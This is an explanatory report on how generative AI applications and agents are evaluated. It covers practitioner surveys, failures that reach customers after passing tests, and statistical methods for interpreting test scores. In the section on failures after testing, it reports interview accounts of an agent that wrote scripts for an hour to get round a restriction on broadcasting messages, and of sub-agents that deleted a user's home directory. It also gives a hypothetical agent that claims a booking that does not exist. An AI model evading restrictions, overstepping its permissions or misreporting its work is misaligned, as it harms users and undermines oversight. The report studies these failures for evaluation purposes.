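# Evaluating generative AI applications: what test results show, and why deployed systems cannot yet be guaranteed to work as intended

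## What is a generative AI application, and what would it mean to guarantee it?

A generative AI application is a software product built around a generative model, a program that produces new text, images or other data in response to a request. Organisations use these applications to answer customers, write code, summarise documents and help staff make decisions. Most are built on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers evaluate these applications by testing them before release and continuing to check them afterwards. How close a good evaluation result comes to a guarantee depends on how the applications work and on what "guarantee" means, since people use the word for promises of very different strength.

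### From a model to an application

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends. In an invented example, if the text so far is "Your refund request has been", the model might assign 0.80 to "approved", 0.12 to "received" and 0.05 to "declined". Most draws will give "approved", but about one in twenty will give "declined", and the rest of the reply will then continue from a refusal. Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely tokens more or less dominant, and with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely ones. Neither makes replies fully repeatable, because other parts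 of the system vary too.

Nobody writes these probabilities by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts deep learning, the technique behind the models, with ordinary software engineering, in which engineers write the instructions. A deep learning model learns its tasks from data, through training that adjusts the strength of the connections between its processing units. So no line inside a language model sets a thirty-day limit for returning a kettle. A reply gets the limit right because of patterns in the training data, or because somebody put the rule into the text that the model received.

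Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, an OpenAI product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product teams, names three basic components: the model, the instructions for how it should behave, and the tools it uses to reach other systems. Some tools only fetch information, such as from a transaction database. Others make changes, such as updating a record or sending an email. Many applications also retrieve documents. Their code searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, so that the reply can rest on this month's policy rather than on whatever was in the training data.

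The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the code that gives the model its instructions, manages what text it receives and controls which tools it can use. An application is an agent if the model takes several steps and acts through tools instead of only answering in text. An agent runs in a loop. The harness calls the model, carries out the tool request in its output, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a reply without a tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit such as a maximum number of turns.

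Much of a generative AI application is ordinary code. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such an application into three layers: an outer shell of interfaces, tool calls and retries, a middle layer that assembles the model's input, and the model itself. Established software tests work well on the shell but need reinterpreting for the middle layer. Ma and colleagues think testing the model requires a different, probabilistic approach. They also warn that many faults start in one layer and surface in another. For example, a formatting error in the shell can garble the prompt, which leads the model to give a bad answer. Testing each layer separately can miss such faults.

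### The refund assistant

A retailer might put an agent in charge of refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The harness retrieves the part of the refund policy on damaged goods. The model requests an order look-up, receives the date and price, and then either requests a refund through a payment tool or refuses, messaging the customer in both cases. The agent handles 100,000 requests a month. Before release, the retailer's team ran it on 500 stored cases, and it passed 475 (95%).

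The retailer and its numbers are invented, but the task is realistic. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. Those same exceptions and judgement make the agent harder to test. A company has little need for a language model if it can write complete rules for approving refunds, but without such rules it will also have trouble writing down the right answer to every test case.

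A 95% pass rate can easily make an application seem better or worse than it is, because it doesn't measure how serious the failures are. If the same rate held in use, an application handling 100,000 requests a month would fail on 5,000 of them. The harm would depend on how many of those failures were clumsy wording and how many were payments to the wrong person. The failure rate in use may also differ from the rate in the test.

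### What conventional software offers a tester

Suppose the retailer had used conventional code, with a rule that grants a refund if the customer returns the item within thirty days. A tester can write down the expected results for days 30 and 31, run both cases, and be fairly confident about days 12 and 45, because the tester can read the line of code that compares the dates. The same input will give the same output tomorrow. Ma and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as when several processes run at once or an outside service responds late, but engineers can usually control these.

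A test oracle is whatever tells testers whether a test has passed. For the thirty-day rule, the oracle is a table of dates and answers. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a magazine column on software engineering, lists what makes an oracle hard to write for a language model: open-ended outputs, several valid responses to one input, strong dependence on context, and variation between runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that correctness for an agent belongs to a range of outputs rather than a single one. For example, two differently worded refusals may both be fine. A check has to let both through and still catch a third that misquotes the policy, and what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking.

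Generalising from one case to similar ones is also riskier. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), three Google practitioners, point out in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that a small change in wording, spelling or even spacing can alter a response dramatically. Passing a test on "my kettle arrived cracked" is some evidence that the application will handle "kettle came broken, want refund", but weaker evidence than passing a test on day 30 gives about day 12.

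An oracle depends on a specification, which is a statement of what the system should and should not do, precise enough to check an output against. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify a result. The task "solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can substitute −1, 0 or 1 and see that the equation holds. An instruction such as "Handle refund requests fairly and in line with our policy" supplies neither. It leaves open whether a parcel that the courier left in the rain counts as damaged in transit, and whether the assistant may make an exception for a customer of ten years' standing. Two sensible managers could disagree on these questions, and until they settle them, there is no fact about whether the assistant handled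 such requests correctly.

Stoica and colleagues cite a real failure in which an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about eligibility for a refund, which the airline then had to honour. They propose specifying the policies against which the system can verify its answers, and having the chatbot ask the customer to clarify ambiguous questions. This would help when a chatbot misquotes a rule, but it would help less in the example of the courier and the rain, where the rule itself is unclear.

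In *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?*, an article for the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, Wampler admits that he and most other enterprise developers do not know how to test generative AI applications. He also shows that these applications differ from conventional software in degree. In his example of a healthcare chatbot, when a patient asks for a repeat prescription, the model only has to recognise the request, and the chatbot then sends a fixed reply. The reply is as predictable as any other code, but the model's recognition of the request is not.

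### What evaluation consists of

Evaluation means measuring a system's behaviour on chosen inputs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines some useful terms. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. The outcome is the state of the world at the end of the trial, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

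The guide's worked test case for a refund agent shows how many checks a single "pass" can combine. One grader checks the records to confirm that the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund went through. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. The agent is limited to ten turns. A language model grades whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. The team must decide whether an agent has to satisfy every grader or only reach a combined score, and the pass rate depends on that decision.

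Five forms of evaluation come up often. In an offline evaluation, a team runs the application without real users on a test set, a collection of stored cases that each have an expected answer or a marking rule. In expert review, people who know the subject grade the outputs. A model judge is a language model that does this grading in their place, faster and at larger scale. An A/B test sends some live users to one version and some to another, and compares the results. Monitoring means tracking errors, complaints and other signals after release. The forms overlap, since an expert or a model judge can grade both stored cases and live conversations.

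Rudd and colleagues distinguish "golden" test sets, which people have labelled, from "silver" ones, which a model has generated under human supervision. They want both kinds to resemble real use, but before release this is partly a matter of luck, because nobody has yet seen real use. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore relies on offline evaluation to catch the failures a team already knows to look for, and on live evaluation to reveal new ones. The drawback of monitoring, as Anthropic notes, is that a problem reaches users before the team hears of it.

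There is no settled standard for evaluating generative AI applications, so two companies that both report a score of 95% may have tested in quite different ways. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge, and invited comments on a draft guide until the end of March 2026.

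### Three strengths of guarantee

In this report, a guarantee is a justified claim that behaviour stays within stated limits under stated conditions, either for every input or with a stated probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, covers both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a probability someone can justify. People also use the word more loosely to mean confidence in how a company built a product and in the safeguards around it.

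Proof for every input is the strongest of these. Suppose the harness blocks any payment larger than the price on the order. An engineer could prove from that code alone that no refund will exceed the recorded price, whatever the model produces. The proof would not show whether the customer deserved a refund, and proving that the model judges this correctly is far harder. Partial proofs are still useful, and the Singapore agenda allows for guarantees that cover only some modules of a system.

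Even a proof depends on assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with proofs or similarly rigorous bounds, which require an explicit model of the system's surroundings. It also shows how errors in that model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is 100, this lower bound is about 90%.

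A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee that, under stated operating conditions, failures occur in no more than a given share of cases, with a given level of confidence. Operating conditions are the inputs, users, data and tools the system encounters in real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in. One may conclude that its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one per million miles. But if other motorists learn that the car always yields and start cutting in front of it, that figure may no longer hold. Similarly, the failure rate measured for the retailer's system could stop holding if customers discover which sentence gets a refund approved.

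Confidence based on process and safeguards usually comes without a number. The retailer might point out that its staff reviewed the instructions and ran the test set, that a person approves large refunds, and that somebody reads the complaints. Anthropic compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, stacked so that the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. Sometimes the layers do yield a figure. If two checks each miss one bad refund in twenty, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same bad refund one time in four hundred. However, the misses are unlikely to be independent if both checks rely on similar language models. Without a stated limit or probability, this kind of confidence is assurance and not, strictly, a guarantee, though it is often what a supplier has to offer.

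Dalrymple and colleagues rate verification methods on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing scores 1, a standardised set of tests scores 2, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure scores 9. They count only 8 and above as strong. They are concerned with systems on which lives may depend, and weaker verification can be reasonable for a refund desk.

Stoica and colleagues take "works as intended" to mean that an application meets its specification. Taken literally, that allows no exceptions and so requires proof. Hardly anyone holds a refund desk to that standard, whether people or software run it. A manager who uses the phrase is most likely making a statistical claim, that the assistant decides correctly on nearly all the requests customers actually send. The manager usually also has in mind a short list of things that must never happen, such as sending one customer's address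 to another. A high success rate is not enough for those, because at 100,000 requests a month, 99.9% still leaves a hundred failures.

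## How do organisations test these systems, and how often do tested systems fail?

The retailer in the refund example tested its assistant on 500 stored cases before release. Many real teams have no such cases to test on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 agents that organisations had deployed to real users, and 15 of the teams worked without a test set.

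Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed the teams behind the 20 agents, at organisations ranging from start-ups to global companies, and collected 306 valid survey responses from people who build agents. Of those responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot phase. They call both kinds "deployed", which includes some systems still on trial, six of them among the 20 interview cases. Every survey question was optional, and the main figures on evaluation methods come from 31 answers.

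### People do most of the checking

Those 31 respondents could name more than one method. Human checking was the most common, named by 23 respondents (74%), followed by model judges with 16 (52%) and fixed rules with 13 (42%). The respondents were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share for human checking could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

Experts help write test cases and judge the answers before release, and after release a person often decides whether to act on what the agent suggests. In one of the interview cases, an agent recommends how to deal with a software incident and an engineer carries out the recommendation. Of 60 deployed agents in the survey, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. The retailer's assistant, which pays refunds on its own, would have less supervision than many of these.

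If the engineer spots a bad recommendation and ignores it, no customer notices, and the mistake may never be counted. So an agent with a good record under close supervision could do much worse alone.

All the interviewed teams that use model judges pair them with human review. In two cases, the judge gives each response a confidence score, and an expert reviews the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. The sample matters because the judge can be wrong even when its confidence score is high, and nobody would otherwise check those responses.

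The 15 teams without a test set rely on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring, all of which need live users. Of the five teams that built test sets, one had experts write the correct answers from scratch, and four assembled theirs from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Several teams in different fields came to use the same routine. They start with a set of trusted questions and answers, collect what users actually ask, and add to the set with an expert's help.

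Much testing is less formal than this. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 who build products on language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Twelve started with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system out and seeing whether the answers felt right. Seventeen collected user feedback, 15 worked with experts and 13 had tried automated tests. Only three were actively using a model judge, a much smaller share than in Pan and colleagues' survey, so such figures can vary widely between small groups. None of the 19 used the big public benchmarks to evaluate their product, and one described them as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

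A vibe check can include numerical scores. One participant, who was working on a creative-writing assistant, kept a huge spreadsheet of replies in the voices of different characters, read them aloud and scored each prompt out of ten. Although the procedure was careful, the scores reflected one person's taste.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to how language models behave, and that researchers should help teams improve them rather than try to replace them. They have a point, since somebody has to notice that a chatbot sounds patronising before anybody can write a test for it. But a manager cannot learn from a vibe check how often the system fails, because usually nobody has written down how many cases they tried or what would have counted as a failure.

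Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, which found that even there only 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms. The study drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses.

### Why test sets are scarce and feedback arrives late

One of Pan and colleagues' cases is an agent that helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. To build a test set, the team needed past requests with the right answer for each. Regulated fields have little public data of this kind, so experts had to assemble and label the cases, which took months.

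Live use does not make up for this quickly. A coding agent's mistake may show up within minutes, when the program fails to compile or a test fails. The insurance agent's mistakes show up only through their consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. If the agent overlooks a condition in a patient's policy, the request can look fine when it is sent, and the agent may repeat the mistake on hundreds of other requests before the insurer objects. Even then, the objection is not clear evidence of a mistake, because insurers also reject well-prepared requests.

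Teams that serve many clients have a different difficulty, because a test set written for one client is of little use for the next. One company in the study supplies agents for customer communication, and each client has its own tools and local way of speaking. Such teams fall back on A/B tests and client feedback.

Many teams also have nothing to compare the agent with. Only 39% of the survey respondents who answered this question compare their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human staff, and 26% think no meaningful comparison exists. One interviewed team had built an agent for human resources work that a mix of people and software used to handle, and could not isolate anything to measure it against. Similarly, if the retailer had never checked its staff's refund decisions, it would know that the assistant failed 5% of the test cases, but not whether its staff fail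 2% or 10%.

### From a score to a fix

A team that has a test set and a score may still not know what to do next. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. It was the most common of five challenges, and 17 of their 19 participants described it. Thirteen participants struggled to define what to measure and what counted as good, and thirteen struggled to choose a method. Ten had trouble agreeing with colleagues on the evaluation's purpose, and ten ran into practical obstacles such as unstable services or the cost of expert time.

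Vague test results are part of the trouble. One team had a varied group of people try its chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The developers had not noticed this, but accepted her account of her experience. They could not tell from her comment whether to change the tone of the instructions, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

A precise score can be just as hard to use, because so many parts of the system could have produced it. If the refund assistant quotes an out-of-date rule, the search may have retrieved the wrong document, the instructions may have obscured the right one, or the model may have ignored it. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording what happens. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, but one participant described a fault that came from six things in combination. If each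 of six components has two settings, there are 64 possible versions. A team that changes one component at a time from its starting version tries only six of the other 63, so it can miss a fault that disappears only when two components change together.

Some of the gap has little to do with technology, because evaluations sometimes have no influence on the decision to release a product. One participant's colleagues could not agree on a measure of quality and settled on "groundedness", meaning whether an answer rests on the documents the system retrieved, because they objected to it least. When the participant asked what they would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was that they would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product. Another participant described evaluations that arrived late in development, and the team released the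 product anyway, with its known faults.

Van der Maden and colleagues propose settling these matters before building. For each component, the team writes down the most likely failure, how to detect it and what to adjust in response. One participant already works in a similar way, deriving requirements from the outcomes that must not happen and tying every test to a requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement the system did not meet, though the team may still have to work out which component caused the failure.

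### Coding agents have tests, but builders don't trust them

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, from 12 organisations, between February and May 2026. Eighteen lacked a trustworthy signal of whether their agent's output was really good, even though software engineering should be an easy case. Pan and colleagues name coding agents as a rare example where compilers and tests provide quick verification.

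The interviewees gave several reasons. Teams often judge an agent by the code's existing tests simply because they are available. These tests may be out of date, or may reject a solution better than the one their writer had in mind. The tests also mainly check whether the code works, and working code can still be insecure or very hard to maintain. One interviewee thought the main difference between an excellent senior developer and a strong graduate was taste in where and how to change the code, but did not know how to measure it.

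The same interviewee could also run the same model in the same harness twice and get different results, and so could not tell whether a failure came from chance or from a flaw in the harness. Another interviewee found that developers optimised for public benchmarks so deliberately that the benchmarks stopped being useful as a reference within about three months. Good tests are also expensive to build and run. Setting up a realistic environment takes a lot of work that isn't visible in the final score, and running the whole evaluation after every code change can cost more than a team can afford.

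These teams still put effort into testing. One interviewee's company builds its own test sets for almost every feature, and at another a data-science team runs evaluations after each deployment. Teams increasingly write their evaluation criteria early and use the results to guide development. By contrast, 15 teams in Pan and colleagues' study had no test set, but the two studies' samples differ. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees in the later study work for large technology companies, and all of them build tools for programmers, which are easier to test than an AI insurance agent.

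Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 builders about possible remedies. About 78% rated it effective to run executable checks first, use model judges only where necessary, and keep updating the test cases. About 71% said the same of using results from live use as a check. One regulated organisation does this by pairing each agent with a second agent that tracks whether people adopt the first one's work, whether it prevents defects and how it affects the business. The survey ratings are the builders' opinions and do not measure how many failures either practice prevents.

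### Passing the tests, then failing a customer

The most direct evidence on failures after testing comes from surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on the August 2026 survey of 140 respondents. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least once in the previous twelve months, an agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

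The August figure of 61% is higher than the earlier results, but it covers only organisations that test before release. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, half of 157 enterprises had released an agent that passed their evaluations and then failed a customer. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* puts the July share at just under half of all organisations surveyed, including those that do not test before release. If 80% of August's respondents tested before release, 61% of them would be 49% of the whole sample, and the share would not have risen since July.

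It is tempting to read 61% as a failure rate, but it counts organisations. The retailer would give the same answer whether its assistant had wronged one customer during the year or, at a 5% failure rate on 1.2 million requests, 60,000 of them. Nor does it give the chance that a tested feature will fail. Suppose that every organisation released k features in the year, and that each had the same independent chance p of passing its tests and then failing a customer. The share of organisations with at least one such failure would be

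1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For this to equal 61%, p must be 61% if each organisation released one feature, about 9% if each released ten, and about 2% if each released fifty. These values of p are not estimates, because real organisations differ in size and care, but they show that the survey figure is consistent with very different failure rates.

The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a failure. Some may have been thinking of a rude reply and others of a leak of customer data. It is unclear whether 61% is too low or too high overall. Respondents will have missed some failures, which would make it too low. But VentureBeat surveyed readers and panel members who chose to take part, and people who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer questions about reliability, which would make it too high.

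I would still expect the basic finding to survive a better survey, because it asks for so little.

Three surveys in a row found that around half or more of organisations had at least one bad case in a year. Passing a test does not guarantee that a system will work as intended in ordinary commercial use. But the surveys do not show that testing is useless, since they do not count the faults that tests caught before release or compare organisations that test with similar ones that don't.

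VentureBeat also asked whether organisations let some changes go live after automated evaluation alone, without human review. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% said in August that they already allowed this for particular low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it within a year. The combined share, 56%, was down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

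Plumb considers whether the shift arose because the August sample contained more people with the final say on buying AI products (53%, against 44% in July). The share also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%, and Plumb concludes that the shift is meaningful. However, different people answered each month, so the samples may differ in other ways. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, which suggests that the August respondents came from rather different organisations. The rise in human review is statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance in drawing a sample, not for who chooses to respond.

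Few of the surveyed enterprises trust automated evaluation. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary of VentureBeat's July survey, puts the share at 13% of 108, or about 14 enterprises, up from 5% a month earlier. VentureBeat also found that enterprises whose agents had passed an evaluation and then failed were the most likely to remove people from the review process. They may have learned nothing from the failure, or they may run more agents than other companies, which would give them more failures and more reason to automate the reviews.

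A larger survey by Sinch, a company that sells communications software, has a similar limitation. It questioned 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, and in 16% of cases it was that nobody could work out what had gone wrong. The share that had withdrawn an agent was higher, at 81%, among organisations with the most mature governance. Their agents may be worse, but it is equally possible that their monitoring catches problems sooner and that they are readier to act.

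Interviews give a better idea of how bad a failure can be. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent in a live system that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way round a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another described an agent that launched several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Neither account includes how often similar agents did the same work without trouble.

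None of these studies gives a failure rate per system or per request. Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a system runs without failure for a given period in a given environment, but their survey asks builders which problems trouble them most instead of measuring this probability. Of 29 respondents, 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, first. The researchers describe their results as evidence of how teams work, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems.

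Records of real use could supply what the surveys lack. Lyu and colleagues cite an analysis of where coding agents and the developers using them diverged in 20,574 real sessions. A company can also study its own records. The retailer could draw a random sample from each month's 100,000 refund requests, have experienced staff decide each one without seeing the assistant's answer, and count how many disagreements were the assistant's mistakes.

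## What does a test score prove statistically?

The usual formulas for uncertainty apply to a random sample of real refund requests, but not to a test set that somebody wrote at a desk. They assume that each test case is an independent draw from the operating conditions. Each kind of request must turn up in the test about as often as customers send it, and picking one case must not make another more likely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The score is then an estimate of how the system would do on that whole population.

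Few test sets are made this way. A team that builds one from support tickets may choose the tickets people remember, and a team that invents its cases will leave out any it didn't think of. Graders also make mistakes. But even if we assume for now that the retailer's 500 cases are a random sample of requests and that every grade is correct, a good deal of uncertainty remains.

### How precise is 95%?

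If the assistant's true pass rate is p, its score on n independent cases varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a pass rate of 95% and 500 cases, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the score, so a score of 95% gives an interval from 93.1% to 96.9%.

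The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is usually a better choice. It contains every value of p that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that belongs to that p. With p̂ for the observed score and z for 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 475 passes in 500 cases, this gives a range of about 92.7% to 96.6%. At 100,000 requests a month, the retailer should therefore be prepared for about 3,400 to 7,300 failures.

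The "95%" describes the method. If the retailer drew many fresh samples of 500 and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. The retailer has only one sample and cannot tell whether its interval contains the true rate.

With 500 cases, it hardly matters which formula the retailer uses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the choice matters more in small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples.) They drew 100 true pass rates at random and simulated 200 tests for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the textbook "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The textbook formula also fails when a system passes every case, because the interval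 shrinks to zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

Miller recommends the textbook formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for tests with thousands of questions. But specialised tests are often much smaller because expert labels are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated 2 million dollars. For these smaller tests, they recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian intervals, which start from a neutral assumption about the pass rate and update it with the results. Both take only a few lines of code, so a team has little reason not to use them.

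### When nothing fails

Suppose the assistant had passed all 500 cases. A system with a true failure rate of p passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 500 test cases with no failures, the ceiling is 0.6%, so a system with a perfect score could still fail about 600 of every 100,000 requests.

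The rule is especially useful for failures that must never happen. The retailer's assistant failed 25 of its 500 cases. If none of those failures involved sending one customer's address to another, the rule applies to address leaks separately, and the test result is compatible with up to 600 leaks a month. The real number is probably lower, but the test alone cannot show that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Failures a month at that rate |
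|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 every ten months |

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A team that fixes the fault needs new test cases to claim 3/n again, because it has adjusted the system to pass the old ones.

### Would the test notice a worse version?

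The retailer will also want to compare versions. Suppose that somebody rewrites the assistant's instructions and the true pass rate falls from 95% to 92%, adding 3,000 failures a month. Testers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. If each version runs on its own random sample, the number of cases each one needs is

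n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With 500 cases per version, the power is only about 49%, so the retailer would miss the drop about half the time. A team in this position may well see that the new version scored lower, note that the difference is not statistically significant, and release it.

The retailer can do much better by running both versions on the same cases. Most of the cases are easy for both versions or hard for both, and only the cases on which they disagree carry information about which is better. If the versions disagree on a share d of the cases, the number needed becomes

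n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If 4% of all cases passed on the old version but fail on the new one, and 1% did the reverse, then d is 5% and about 430 cases are enough. If 6% newly fail and 3% newly pass, d rises to 9% and the number needed rises to about 780. The retailer's 500 cases would be enough in the first situation but not in the second. Pairing requires nothing extra as long as the team saves the result of every case and not only the total.

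Miller makes the same point in general terms. The variance of the difference between two scores (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their separate variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is positive if both systems tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is halved. Miller's worked example reduces it by only a third, which appears to be a mistake, and arrives at 969 questions to detect a three-point difference. Halving it instead gives about 727. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still a reasonable rough guide, but most internal test sets have far fewer.

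### Cases that resemble one another

A team can quickly enlarge a test set by rewriting one good case, changing the cracked kettle to a teapot, then a vase, and so on until there are ten cases. If the assistant misunderstands the policy on breakages, it may fail all of them, so the ten cases contain little more information than the first did.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with a quantity called the design effect:

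1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. Suppose the retailer's 500 cases were 50 complaints, each in ten versions, with ρ at 0.3. The design effect would be 3.7, so the 500 cases would be as informative as about 135 independent ones. The interval around the 95% score would widen to roughly 90% to 98%.

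The value of 0.3 is invented, and real values vary widely. Qiu (2026) measured ρ on two public benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The first is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template appears many times with different details, and its ρ was about 0.74. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when a test used 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was the same width in both cases because its formula doesn't account for templates, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

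The other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Tasks from the same project had much less in common here, with ρ at about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how closely results within each group agree. On one reading-comprehension test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. This method works well with many groups, but a test with few groups contains too little information about how much they differ. Qiu found that with ten templates, intervals from a related method, which resamples whole templates, contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from other data and widening the interval accordingly raised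 this coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores on single attempts. A company that has kept results from earlier tests can therefore use them to work out how many different sources its next test needs.

Repeated runs of the same case also form a group. If the retailer runs 100 cases five times each, it has 100 independent cases, not 500. The repeats help by averaging out chance variation in the assistant's replies, but they don't reduce the variation that comes from which cases were chosen for the test. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, even unlimited repeats remove only two thirds of the variance.

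### The same questions, or others like them?

The assistant passed 475 of the 500 cases, and a buyer who cares only about those cases can rely on that count without estimating any uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

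Benchmark accuracy is measured on a fixed set of questions, so it is uncertain only because the assistant's replies can vary between runs. If the replies were identical every time, the 95% score would be exact. Estimates of generalised accuracy are also uncertain because the test uses only a sample of the possible questions, so their confidence intervals are wider. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without there being enough evidence to tell which is better at questions of that kind. A retailer choosing between suppliers needs to compare generalised accuracy, because next month's customers will ask different questions from the 500 in the test.

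Keller and colleagues estimated both quantities for 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They used simple averages and also generalised linear mixed models, which are standard in other fields. In a basic version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. By fitting all the results together, the evaluator can estimate ability, difficulty and the variation between runs at once.

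The mixed models and the simple averages gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy, but the mixed models' intervals were narrower. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, this extra precision depends on stronger assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

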